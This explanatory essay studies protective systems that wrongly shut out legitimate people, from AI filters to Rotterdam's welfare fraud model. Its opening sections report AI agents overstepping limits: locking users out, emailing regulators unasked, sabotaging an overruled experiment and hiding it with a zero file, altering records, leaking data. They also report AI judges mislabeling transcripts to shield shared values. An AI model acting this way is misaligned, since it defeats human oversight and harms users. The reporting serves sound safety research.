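Anthropic reported in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that the model would sometimes act against its users. This happened when the users were doing something egregiously wrong, the model had a command line through which it could change their systems, and its instructions included a phrase such as "take initiative" or "act boldly". Under these conditions it frequently took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or sending mass emails to journalists and police. Subtler instructions led to similar but somewhat milder actions.

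In one test, the model worked as an information assistant at a fictional drug company. Its instructions were to follow its conscience, even against routine procedures. A simulated user asked a simple, loosely related question. The model searched the files, found a plan to hide 55 serious adverse events from the US drug regulator, and emailed that regulator and a government inspector, copying the financial regulator and a news organisation. It did all this in a single turn, so the user had no chance to intervene.

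Anthropic described lockouts only as happening "frequently" and gave no rate. The closest figure comes from 414 test conversations on many subjects, which a classifier searched for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. It found 58 cases for Opus 4 and 42, 45 and 36 for three other Claude models. The gap between 58 and 45 could be due to chance, and all four counts depend on which situations the testers chose to stage. But Opus 4's actions were often more extreme than the other models' actions.

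The invented drug company was committing fraud, so the emails were not a false positive. Anthropic worried that the model might do the same after seeing incomplete or misleading files. A user it had locked out would then struggle to show it the missing document.

Other companies' models behaved similarly. Soon after the system card appeared, Theo Browne built SnitchBench, which gives various models evidence of wrongdoing and the means to report it. In *How often do LLMs snitch?*, Willison (2025) thought it showed that the problem was less specific to Claude than people had assumed.

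### Reporting a company for dumping clean water

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that automates such tests. One AI model plays the users and simulates the tools, the model under test responds, and another model scores the conversation. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

In one set of tests, the testers gave agents in invented organisations a routine task, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and hid evidence of wrongdoing in the files. Whether a model tried to report the wrongdoing depended heavily on how much freedom its instructions gave it and whether the organisation's leaders were involved.

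In some versions, the company's supposed offence plainly hurt nobody. It might be releasing clean water into the sea, for example, or making sweets with sugar. Models sometimes tried to report it anyway, which is a false positive. Anthropic suggests that the models may have been following familiar story patterns more than consistently trying to reduce harm. If so, they treated a secretive memo and a complicit boss as a proxy for wrongdoing, much as the axe served as a proxy in the invented gate example.

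Anthropic also compared seven models while changing one feature of the scenario at a time. Removing the model's freedom to act generally lowered its whistleblowing score more than removing the wrongdoing did. An operator's casual instruction to "act boldly" may therefore affect an agent's behaviour more than the facts do. In the original scenario, scores ranged from about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.25 for GPT-5. The scores are averages of a judge's ratings and don't measure how often a model reported something harmless.

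### Unrequested action by newer models

For *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic repeated the general tests with 181 scenarios and found that newer models did better on most measures. OpenAI's GPT models were the least likely to take surprising, high-impact actions on their own initiative.

Agents still took such actions often in more detailed tests. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, ran each model 20 times through several long scenarios. In one, an agent at an AI company had objected to an experiment because it might remove another AI model's ability to withdraw consent, and the project's leader had overruled it. All 12 models then blocked or altered the work without permission in at least 2 of 20 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13. Most told the team. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 runs and hid it in 11, once by swapping in a file of zeros so that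 the experiment appeared to succeed but did nothing.

The researchers had authority to run the experiment. Whether stopping them was a false positive depends on whether the experiment harmed the other AI model, which is disputed.

In another scenario, the agent worked on the laptop of a founder who was closing his company and had moved $35,000 to his own account. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent investors the misleading figure he wanted, then found stronger evidence of fraud and passed it to the company's lawyer. He told it to stop, but it later warned the investors not to rely on the figure. Yet in nearly identical circumstances, GPT-5.5 altered records in ways that could hide evidence against him in 13 of 20 runs.

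Leaks to outsiders were rarer. When managers at a simulated AI company told an agent to drop its concern about a misleading safety result, models sent confidential information outside the company in 9 of 260 runs. No model did so in more than three of 20 runs.

Lynch and colleagues point out that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules for their models favoured refusing to help over taking protective action. They quote a version of OpenAI's rules that forbids a model from "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality".

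### What staged tests can show about real use

A staged test can show that a model is capable of a behaviour and which conditions make it more likely, but not how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary work. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures and adjusted those scenarios while testing particular models, so the rates they report are not a fair way to rank the models.

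It is also unclear whether tests exaggerate the problem. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, several models took less initiative, apparently because they missed clues that now came later and among duller material. A real agent might miss them too. But tests could also understate the problem, because models may behave better than usual when they recognise a test. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which suppressing a model's internal signs of recognising a test raised its rate of blackmail from zero to about 7 percent.

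Tests also contain far more wrongdoing than most offices do. Suppose businesses run agents in a million offices, and the files in 100 of them contain evidence of serious fraud. If the agents detected 90 percent of the frauds and wrongly flagged only one innocent office in 1,000, they would raise 90 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. An investigator could sort the alarms if the agents only reported them, but if the agents locked accounts instead, about 1,000 innocent offices would immediately lose access.

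Agents have exceeded their permissions outside simulations, but the incidents Anthropic described in three 2026 reports were not attempts to protect anyone. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a British government security test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes four other incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration gave them internet access. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* describes milder cases, including one in which Claude wrongly submitted a sensitive form on a real website.

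Monitoring ordinary work gives a better idea of how often agents overstep limits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the company caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of the internal responses it monitored. In these cases too, the model was trying to finish a user's task, so they are not evidence that agents lock out people they suspect.

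### From a locked account to large-scale exclusion

The argument that protective agents could shut people out on a very large scale has four premises:

1. People give a capable system the goal of preventing some harm.
2. Success is a matter of harms prevented, and the access that legitimate people lose doesn't count.
3. The system controls entry to things people need, such as money, medicine, communication or land.
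4. The people it excludes can't get the decision reversed.

If all four hold, broad exclusion may be the easiest way for the system to succeed. As in the argument about side effects, the system could exclude people without being hostile to them if its objective gave their access no value. Those people would lose something essential, and nobody could correct the mistake.

Protective goals are already common in automated systems, such as those that check for fraud, filter content or ban accounts. But these systems mostly choose from a short list of responses. Evidence about capable agents that choose their own methods comes mainly from simulations.

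There is also good evidence that some organisations leave lost access out of their calculations, as HMRC did when it forecast the return on its child benefit checks. Anthropic, by contrast, tracks its filters' false positives and reduced them in Fable 5.1, although it chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model was more capable. Whether an agent would ignore lost access of its own accord is conjecture. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Claude Opus 4.5 wanted a colleague to reveal a safety problem but warned her that she might lose her job, so it was at least considering the consequences for other people.

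Automated systems already control access to some necessities, including welfare payments and the online accounts people use to earn a living, but no system described so far controls most of what a person needs. That would require either one very powerful system or many organisations using copies of the same model, and any estimate of how likely either is would be a forecast.

There is strong evidence that exclusions are hard to reverse. Users have struggled to appeal against Meta's bans, and Robodebt lasted four years. But people could switch these systems off once they decided to, and it is only conjecture that a system could keep people out after its owners tried to stop it.

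The conclusion is less certain than any single premise because it needs all four. If the premises were independent and each had a 50 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 6 percent. They probably aren't independent, since an organisation that doesn't count lost access has little reason to build a good appeals process. Robodebt also showed that severe harm can occur even if some of the premises are false.

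### Accuracy, rivals and human control

Better models may tell legitimate people from others more accurately. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter within eight weeks. Claude Opus 4.8 overrode the simulated researchers in 5 runs, while Opus 4.6 did so in 13. But better judgement would not help people whose right the operator refuses to recognise, such as the firewood gatherers.

Organisations may also give a better model more power. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called that model its best aligned by a significant margin, but also probably its greatest alignment-related risk. This is because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it goes wrong. If mistakes became ten times rarer but each one hurt twenty times as many people, the total harm would double.

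Competition can also help people who are wrongly shut out, as it did for the vaccine researcher who switched to DeepSeek, but this depends on rivals making different mistakes. Suppose three banks each wrongly reject 2 percent of honest applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three will reject only 8 honest applicants in a million. If they all use the same model and the same data, the number could be as high as 20,000. Competition can't help someone who needs a government benefit or the forest beside their village, since neither has an alternative.

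Legal action and human owners have also stopped several harmful systems, though often late. Owners of AI agents can act in advance by limiting the agents' permissions. In the simulation with Claude Opus 4.5, a block on outside email stopped the agent from contacting auditors. The agent then gave its hesitant colleague evidence and helped her word a question to outside researchers, which she posted. Technical limits can therefore block an agent's own actions, but they don't necessarily prevent it from influencing people.

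Owners increasingly use other AI models to check what an agent has done. Lynch and colleagues asked AI judges to label transcripts in which a model had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86 percent of the time when told that the correct one would help train such refusals out of future models, and 17 percent of the time when told that the wrong one would. A stricter definition of compliance cut the 86 percent figure to 7 percent, partly because the judge often declined to answer. The transcripts concerned values that Claude models tend to defend, and models from other companies made far fewer such errors. But a judge that shares an agent's objection may fail to report what the agent did.

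### When doing nothing is also harmful

An agent that kept quiet about the falsified drug trial would have left patients exposed to a dangerous medicine. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that whistleblowing by artificial agents should be protected and perhaps even required, within institutions that verify reports and guard against false ones. Anthropic accepts that such reports could in principle prevent some large-scale harms, but considers them generally inappropriate for current systems, which often see only part of a situation or misunderstand it, and might leak private information.

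An agent that refuses to help doesn't become an accomplice, but the drug company's staff could still falsify the trial themselves. This is a serious objection to any rule that an agent should never do more than refuse. It is a much stronger argument for reporting than for lockouts, because an investigator can check a report before anyone loses access, while a lockout takes effect on the agent's judgement alone. The case for a lockout is strongest during an attack, when waiting for a person to act could do more harm than briefly stopping the wrong user.

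## Designs that keep legitimate people inside the boundary

Any protective system, not just an AI agent, can respond mildly to weak suspicion, such as by reporting it, and lock people out only when the suspicion is strong.

### Milder responses

In the larger reserve, when a missed harm was 500 times as bad as a wrongful block, the gate shut out everyone without a permit, including villagers whose claims were still pending. These people made 9,990 harmless visits a year and 99.1 harmful ones, about 1 percent of the total.

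Suppose the gate can also hold a visitor for ten minutes while a ranger looks in her bag. The wait is a fiftieth as bad for her as losing the trip, and the ranger catches 90 percent of the poachers. The table gives the yearly harm, counting a wrongful block as 1.

| Response to visitors without a permit | Cost to harmless visitors | Cost of missed harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit | 0 | 49,550 | 49,550 |
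| Hold for a check | 200 | 4,955 | 5,155 |
| Block | 9,990 | 0 | 9,990 |

Holding people costs about half as much as blocking them. It also replaces the single threshold with two. Let c be the cost of the wait to a harmless visitor and m the share of harm that the check misses. Holding is better than admitting when

p × (1 − m) × C_FN > (1 − p) × c,

and blocking is better than holding when

p × m × C_FN > (1 − p) × (C_FP − c).

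With these figures, the gate should hold anyone whose probability of harm is between about 0.004 and 1.9 percent and block anyone above that. Some people who used to walk straight in now have to wait, but the villagers with pending claims get in. Permit holders, at 0.001 percent, don't have to stop.

The table leaves out the rangers' wages. If each check cost the department more than about half as much as a wrongful block, blocking would be cheaper. Small delays also add up, since a woman held at the gate fifty times loses the equivalent of a whole trip. A ten-minute delay may also be too long for the midwife who crosses the reserve at night.

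The security objection is that a mild response lets some offenders through. If a missed harm is 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, the ten or so poachers who get past the ranger do as much harm as 99,100 wrongful blocks, and blocking is again far less harmful. Graded responses therefore work best for moderate harms.

Anthropic uses a graded response, passing flagged requests to a weaker model instead of blocking them. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 succeeded 52.6 percent of the time and Opus 5, the weaker model, 29.0 percent. By this rough measure, sending a scientist's harmless task to Opus lowers her chance of success by 23.6 percentage points, less than half the loss from blocking it. An attacker also gets the weaker model's help, though Opus has filters of its own.

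### Verified access for security defenders

Verified access lets a system help a defender whose identity someone has checked, while still refusing a stranger who sends the same request.

Anthropic's general models block most cybersecurity work. The company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) argues that defenders need the most capable tools, and its *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers of access.

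| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming weaknesses | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | None |

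Every tier prohibits some activities, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks. In return for fewer blocks, members normally have to let Anthropic keep their data, and its staff may review what its automated systems flag.

The lowest tier is fairly open. An independent researcher needs a paid plan, a government photo ID and perhaps a live selfie. The higher tiers depend on belonging to an institution. A penetration tester (someone who tests systems by attacking them with permission) can't apply for Red Team Access if she works alone, however skilled she is. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs at least a year's business registration, two certified testers and a recent report, contract or client reference.

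A small hospital under attack could apply for Defense Access, but approval takes two days, and the intruders might have finished by then. If the hospital relies on a security firm, that firm must join the programme itself and then get separate approval to work for clients, which takes about another week. Hospitals and their security firms therefore have to arrange access before an attack.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, lets individuals verify their identity online and lets companies request access for a whole team. OpenAI reserved its more permissive models for a smaller group of invited researchers.

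Exceptions attract abuse, because a thief who steals a verified account gets the same leniency as its owner. In the larger reserve, when a missed harm was 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, admitting permit holders was better than blocking everybody only if permit holders made fewer than about 9 of the 100 harmful visits. Anthropic limits Red Team Access to 75 users per organisation, and it requires Defense Access members to replace their software keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 it will ban long-lived keys in that tier. Such precautions can also shut out legitimate users. If a company using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose their special access until it is back under the limit.

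### Verified access for biologists

The programmes for biologists are harder to join. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals a version of Mythos with biology filters designed for research and development. The company developed it with the US government. When Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.1, it said that only a set of US organisations could use the model for now, and that it was working to add others in the US and abroad. The Nigerian vaccine researcher could not have used it on those terms.

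One of OpenAI's access routes is the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which is for "select institutions" that have service agreements with the company. In describing the programme, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction for some researchers". The programme allows more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still blocks help with weapons.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites applications from organisations whose proposed research fits their institutional mission. Approved uses range from vaccine development to supervised teaching. The terms call for ways to report misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for insider threats. The organisation must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. It must also cover other people's legal claims if someone misuses its access, with an exception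 for some government bodies. Organisations must apply separately, through the GPT-Rosalind application, to use OpenAI's most capable biology models.

A pharmaceutical company can meet these conditions easily, but a four-person laboratory at a poor university may have nobody to put in charge of insider threats and no lawyer to assess the legal risk. An independent biologist has no organisation to apply through. The conditions are themselves a proxy, since having an insider-threat officer shows that an institution has money and staff but is little evidence that its biologists are harmless.

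Price can also be a barrier. Anthropic offers its discounted plan for scientists only to principal investigators at academic or nonprofit research institutions and the researchers in their labs, but any researcher may apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project.

A respected institution may also employ someone dangerous. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. He would have passed most checks of identity and affiliation. He died before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from.

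BioTIER's middle tier consists of questions that only verified researchers should get answered, which assumes that verification programmes reach the researchers who need them. In describing its programme, neither company reports how many applicants it has rejected, which countries those applicants work in, or how often approved users have misused their access. Those figures would show much better than the entry rules whether verification separates harmless biologists from dangerous ones or mainly separates rich institutions from poor ones.

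### Appeals

An appeal helps someone the system has already stopped, unlike verified access, which people apply for in advance. Appeals work best for isolated errors, because if the rule itself is bad, a reviewer who applies it will reach the same result. The person needs to know the reason for the decision, reach someone who can reverse it, and get an answer before the loss becomes permanent.

Anthropic's security programme gives users some ways to contest a decision. In an email about the programme, Anthropic (2026) said that approved users who suspected a false positive could report it through a form and that a team would review the block. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. But both requests go back to the company that made the decision. Anthropic may also withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies, and OpenAI reserves a similar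 power over its biology programme.

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, an online platform that removes a post or suspends an account must generally explain why and say whether it used automation. Except on the smallest platforms, the user then has at least six months to complain free of charge. The platform must reverse a mistaken decision without undue delay, and it may not decide complaints by automated means alone. A company such as Meta, which uses AI to rule on appeals, therefore needs qualified staff to supervise those rulings in the EU.

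A user who is still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in complex cases. Users pay little or nothing, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. But the platform doesn't have to obey the decision. The Act also doesn't require it to restore an account while the dispute continues, and 90 days without customers could ruin a small business.

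According to figures the European Commission published in early 2026, users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions in two years through the first stage, platforms' own complaint systems. Platforms had reversed about 50 million of them, or 30 percent. In the first half of 2025, dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of those they closed.

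These percentages don't show how often platforms make mistakes, because people who appeal are not a random sample of those affected. Suppose two platforms each remove 10,000 posts and receive 1,000 appeals, of which 300 are justified and succeed. Both reverse 30 percent of the removals that users appeal. But if the first platform removed 1,000 posts by mistake and the second removed 6,000, their error rates were 10 percent and 60 percent. Their reversal rates match because users appealed 30 percent of the mistaken removals on the first platform and only 5 percent on the second.

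A reversal doesn't prove that the original decision was a mistake. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, decided more than three-quarters of its early cases against the platforms, but some of those were default decisions, made because the platform had not supplied the disputed content.

Security staff object that explanations teach offenders how to avoid detection. DWP gave this reason for withholding details of its model for Universal Credit advances. The strength of this objection depends on the explanation. If a poacher learns that he was stopped at the gate because of his axe, he can put the axe in a sack. If he learns that he needs a permit, that helps him little if permits are hard to forge. An organisation can therefore safely explain what evidence would change its decision if only legitimate people can easily produce that evidence.

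If an organisation had to restore access whenever it missed the deadline for deciding an appeal, it couldn't keep people out by ignoring their appeals. But offenders could flood it with appeals and wait for the deadline to pass. The Digital Services Act lets platforms temporarily stop handling complaints from users who frequently submit obviously unfounded ones.

### Blocks that expire

An expiry rule ends a block on a fixed date unless the organisation renews it with evidence, so the blocked person doesn't have to act, as they would in an appeal. Expiry also lets the organisation see how the person behaves once unblocked, which it can't do under a permanent block.

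Suppose the larger reserve has kept out everyone with an axe, and the block lapses for 3,000 visits. As before, a missed harm is 500 times as bad as a wrongful block. If 1 visit in 1,000 is harmful, the department should expect three harmful visits, which are as bad as 1,500 wrongful blocks, but it avoids nearly 3,000 wrongful blocks. If 1 visit in 100 is harmful, it should expect 30 harmful visits, which are as bad as 15,000 wrongful blocks. The department can limit this loss by restoring the block after the fifth incident, which would come on average after about 500 visits.

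Offenders may wait for the date when their records are deleted, and the organisation may lose useful information. American credit bureaus must delete a bankruptcy from a person's record after ten years. David Musto found in a 2004 study that people's credit scores then jumped and lenders gave them more credit, but that many later turned out to be riskier borrowers than their new scores indicated.

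Renewal can also become routine. American law ends a declared national emergency after a year unless the president renews it, yet presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran every year since 1979. An expiry rule is more likely to work if the person who renews the block has to give new evidence and isn't blamed for every harm that follows a lapse.

### Limits on wrongful blocks

A limit on how many harmless people a system may stop prevents its operator from ignoring their losses. But a system can stay within a limit on the overall rate and still shut out one class of people. The smaller gate would have met an overall limit of 10 percent while stopping most gathering trips.

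The limit therefore has to apply to each group. If the gate may stop only 10 percent of gathering trips, it can lock for only one in nine of the people whose tools it recognises, chosen at random. On average it would then stop one of the ten poachers instead of nine. This gives the department a strong reason to look for better evidence than an axe. A warden with six tigers left could reasonably refuse the limit until other protection was ready.

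Operators can also meet a limit by recording harmless activities, such as gathering firewood, as offences. Someone other than the operator should therefore define the groups and decide which activities count as harm.

### Protection that doesn't require judging people

Some measures make harm harder or less rewarding for everyone, so nobody has to decide who is suspicious. Examples include dehorning rhinos and fitting cars with electronic immobilisers, which stop the engine from starting without the right key. The EU has required immobilisers in new cars since 1998. Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard found in *The Engine Immobiliser* (2016) that the requirement substantially reduced car theft in the Netherlands, even after accounting for thieves who switched to older cars.

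Fixing the weaknesses in a computer network limits what an attack can achieve, no matter who got help from an AI model. A similar approach to biology could include better ventilation and vaccine stockpiles, which limit the damage from a pathogen without controlling who learns about it.

But such protection is often slow or incomplete. Replacing every old car takes many years, and a hospital can't rebuild its network during an attack. A government might reasonably use a broad block with an expiry date until the other protection is ready.

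### Shared control and consent

None of these designs helps much if the people who run the system don't accept that those outside have a right to be inside. Firewood gatherers could appeal to a forest department that regards gathering as theft, but they would lose. Shared control gives the gatherers a say in what the system is for.

The strongest form is *free, prior and informed consent*, which means a community can accept or refuse a project without pressure, before it begins and knowing what it will involve. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which is not a binding treaty, says that nobody may relocate Indigenous peoples without this consent.

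Communities rarely have this much control over reserves. IUCN's *Reimagining conservation* (2025), published by an international union of governments and conservation groups, reports that governments run 83 percent of the areas listed in global databases of protected and conserved areas. Private owners run more than 9 percent, and Indigenous peoples or local communities run 0.6 percent. Different parties share control of another 1 percent. Governments supply most of the data, so the databases may miss many places that communities protect on their own.

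Shared control can also be a formality. IUCN describes arrangements in which communities have representatives but more powerful partners still set the objectives, define success, allocate the money and own the land. In the example of the invented gate, villagers might sit on a committee that discusses opening hours while the department alone sets the threshold, keeps the pictures and decides whether gathering counts as harm.

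*Tackling barriers to social justice in conservation*, a briefing from the London research institute IIED, reviewed 89 publications and found that consent was "frequently lacking or misapplied" and that people usually needed outside help to use complaint systems. Most of the remedies in these publications didn't require large investments or costly technology. IIED says the evidence overwhelmingly favours local leadership, but it cites the review by Dawson and colleagues, which had only eight cases of full exclusion with ecological results. Dawson also co-wrote the briefing. The case for consent therefore rests more securely on people's rights than on any benefit to wildlife.

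When a government doesn't ask local people first, reversing its decision can take years. In 2019, Montenegro designated the Sinjajevina pastures, which local herding communities have long managed in common, as a military training ground. According to IUCN, the government cancelled the plan only after a five-year campaign.

Consent should also come from the people who use a place, not only from village leaders. At Corbett, some village men liked the cameras because the women came home sooner, so by approving the cameras they would have endorsed the harm to the women. At Kahuzi-Biega, some Batwa chiefs sold access to the forest.

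When software screens people across a whole country, no single village can be consulted, but a body that represents those people can take part in decisions about it. Amsterdam's Participation Council could get variables dropped from the city's welfare model but could not stop the project. With a right to refuse, the council would have ended the project 20 months earlier, though applicants would still have faced biased caseworkers.

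The security objection to requiring consent is that it causes delay. Poachers could kill the last animals of a rare species while a village was still discussing a closure, and attackers could damage a network before a vote was held. An emergency block could start at once and lapse after a few weeks unless the people it shuts out agree to extend it. Most governments would refuse to give biologists such a veto over restrictions on a dangerous pathogen, since a single mistake could kill people who had no vote.

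## Audits that can find wrongful exclusion before release

An organisation can look for wrongful exclusion before anyone loses a payment or a day's firewood by auditing a system before release. The audit has five steps: list everyone who lawfully uses the place or service, write down the proxy the system uses, measure the false positive rate for each group, run the system without letting it act, and apply release conditions set in advance. The list comes first because nobody can measure errors for a group that isn't on it.

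### Who uses the place, and what the proxy is

In the invented gate example, an auditor who started with the permit register would miss villagers with pending claims, the midwife who crosses at night, and herders who come only in the dry season. To find them, the auditor would have to spend time on the path at different hours and seasons, and talk to women and herders as well as village leaders.

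In *The Future of Conservation Lies in Justice-led Technology*, Longdon describes using sound sensors to monitor wildlife at a forest reserve in Ghana. She plans where to put the sensors with residents, who can point out which paths people use, and she asks for consent again at each stage of the research.

The auditor then writes the proxy as a plain sentence, such as "the gate treats a cutting tool as a sign of poaching", and lists everyone who might show that sign for a harmless reason. If a classifier learned its proxy from training data, the auditor has to infer it from the inputs and tests.

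### Error rates for each group

Suppose 100,000 legitimate people use a service, and the system blocks all 1,000 members of one group and nobody else. The overall false positive rate is only 1 percent, and a random sample of users may not reveal the problem either. More than half of random samples of 60 users would include nobody from the blocked group. A sample of 300 would include about three members, and auditors could easily mistake their failures for stray errors.

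Testers therefore have to sample each group separately. If the system wrongly blocks a share r of a group, the chance that n independent tests produce no wrongful block is (1 − r)^n. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95 percent confidence, is the value of r for which

(1 − r)^n = 0.05.

With 60 tests, r is about 5 percent, and with 300 tests it is about 1 percent. So after 60 clean tests, the system might still block 50 members of a group of 1,000. The tests also have to be independent, because 60 pictures of the same woman with the same axe are little better than one.

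Outside auditors often can't get data good enough to find wrongful exclusion before release. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. They gave the simulated auditors summary totals, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them. Removing or altering details in individual records to protect privacy could make estimates of differences between groups much less reliable. Adding random noise to summary totals usually does less damage, so an auditor may learn more from accurate totals for each group than from heavily anonymised records.

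### Paired tests

In a paired test, the auditor gives the system two cases that differ in only one respect. To test the effect of vocabulary, a security engineer could ask a model to "write an exploit" for a flaw in her own server, and then ask for the same program but call it "a test that confirms the flaw". If the model's filter blocks only one request, it is reacting to the wording.

To test the effect of purpose, the auditor keeps the request the same and changes the evidence about why someone is making it. One version might include a contract authorising a test attack, and the other a message in which the network's owner refuses permission. A system that treats both alike is ignoring the purpose. Auditors need to test wording and purpose separately, because wording and danger change together in a benchmark such as BioSecBench-Refusal, where the harmless tasks contain more alarming words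 than the hazardous ones.

Pairs also make small differences easier to detect. Suppose an auditor writes 200 harmless requests in both technical and everyday language. The filter blocks 40 requests in both versions, 20 only in the technical version and 5 only in the everyday one, so it blocks 60 technical requests and 45 everyday ones. If those totals came from two unrelated sets of 200 requests, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in eleven. With pairs, the auditor can look at just the 25 requests where the wording changed the result. Chance would produce a split as uneven as 20 to 5 about four times in 1,000.

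### Running the system without letting it act

Next, the organisation runs the system on real cases without acting on its decisions. At the gate, the software would record whom it would have stopped, but everyone would still walk through. Rangers could then find out what those people were doing, which avoids selective labels.

A run like this has to be long enough to include small groups. If a group makes 1,000 of a reserve's 100,000 visits a year, the department would need nearly four months to observe 300 of that group's visits. Even then, a winter trial would miss gatherers who set out before dawn only in the hot months.

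A silent run also can't show how people will behave once the system affects real decisions. People aren't deterred by a system that can't turn them away, and staff don't start relying on alerts they never see. Amsterdam's welfare model looked fairer than caseworkers in tests without consequences, but its bias had reversed by the live pilot.

### Conditions for not releasing

Before it sees any results, the organisation should decide what would stop the release. Otherwise, managers who have already paid for the system may find reasons to accept whatever error rate it has.

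A department might require 95 percent confidence that the false positive rate is below 5 percent in every listed group. A system with no wrongful blocks in 60 tests would pass. But a fairly good system, with a true rate of 2 percent, would fail about 70 percent of the time. With 300 tests, the department could allow up to eight wrongful blocks with the same confidence, and the fairly good system would pass about 85 percent of the time. The department has to fix the number of tests in advance, because if it keeps adding tests until the system passes, a bad system may eventually pass by chance.

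Some protective systems couldn't meet a limit on wrongful exclusion without letting through a catastrophic harm. A named official could approve a wider safety margin for these systems, but should have to explain why verified access or another narrower measure wouldn't work. Approval could also require a working appeal route on the day of release. Someone outside the project should have the power to enforce both conditions.

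### The reconstruction of Rotterdam's fraud model

Outsiders rarely get enough access to carry out most of these steps. A well-documented exception involves a model that Rotterdam introduced in 2017 to choose welfare recipients for fraud investigations. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model and its training data and published their reconstruction in 2023.

Braun, Constantaras and colleagues spent nearly two years requesting material from governments across Europe, as they describe in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam handed over both its code and the trained model. The city refused to release the training data for privacy reasons, but accidentally included it in the code behind some charts. The data contained no names or postcodes, and the journalists decided that the public interest justified using it.

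The model used 315 pieces of information, including age, languages and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance, to score about 30,000 recipients. Each year, the city investigated the people with the highest scores, an average of 1,000.

The journalists used paired tests. For example, they made two copies of the data, changed everyone to a man in one and to a woman in the other, and scored both. They counted a person as flagged if the score was high enough for the top tenth of the original data. People were 2.2 times as likely to be flagged when their Dutch was listed as poor as when it was listed as good. When the journalists changed several traits at once, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged.

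Changing the recorded gender from man to woman raised the average score by almost 0.02, but the real women scored only 0.01 higher on average than the real men. Other differences between the men and women in the data partly cancelled the effect. A paired test can therefore show how a model uses a trait, but an auditor also has to compare real groups to see who ends up under investigation.

The table shows what an auditor needs for each finding.

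| Finding | Material needed |
|---|---|
| The inputs included language skills and comments on appearance | List of inputs |
| The training data covered only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880 | Training data and population figures |
| About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21 percent in a random sample | Past results and a random sample |
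| The model was only 50 percent better than random selection | The city's own performance tests |
| Poor Dutch made a high score more likely | Working model and individual records |
| False positive rate for each group (not measured) | Result of each person's investigation |

The small number of young people mattered because age affected scores more than any other input. The model also performed poorly. If random checks found violations in 21 percent of cases and the model found them 50 percent more often, about two-thirds of the people it selected had done nothing wrong.

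Rotterdam could have made nearly all these findings before using the 2020 version that the journalists tested, because it had the model, the data and the results of past investigations. Its code included a script to check whether the model selected too many people of a particular age, gender, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that the city could have found the biases before launch by examining the model's categories and the history of Dutch welfare. That would probably have raised doubts about the language inputs. But categories alone can't show which way a bias will run. The model gave high scores to fewer Turkish speakers than their share of the data would suggest, which few people would have predicted.

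The journalists couldn't calculate false positive rates in their reconstruction because the city withheld the results of individual investigations. They could show that the model gave some groups higher scores, but not how much of the difference fell on people who had followed the rules. Their data also contained a far higher proportion of rule-breakers than the city's welfare population.

Rotterdam had already paused the model in 2021, after government-backed auditors found that people couldn't tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data could produce biased results, as Lighthouse Reports and WIRED report. The city says its own tests also found bias that it couldn't remove even after changing the inputs four times. The model had been in use for about four years when the city paused it. According to van Schie and colleagues, the city abandoned it in 2023, after the journalists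 published their findings.

### Assessments required by governments

Governments have begun to require some assessment before release, but mostly in the form of written answers and not measured error rates.

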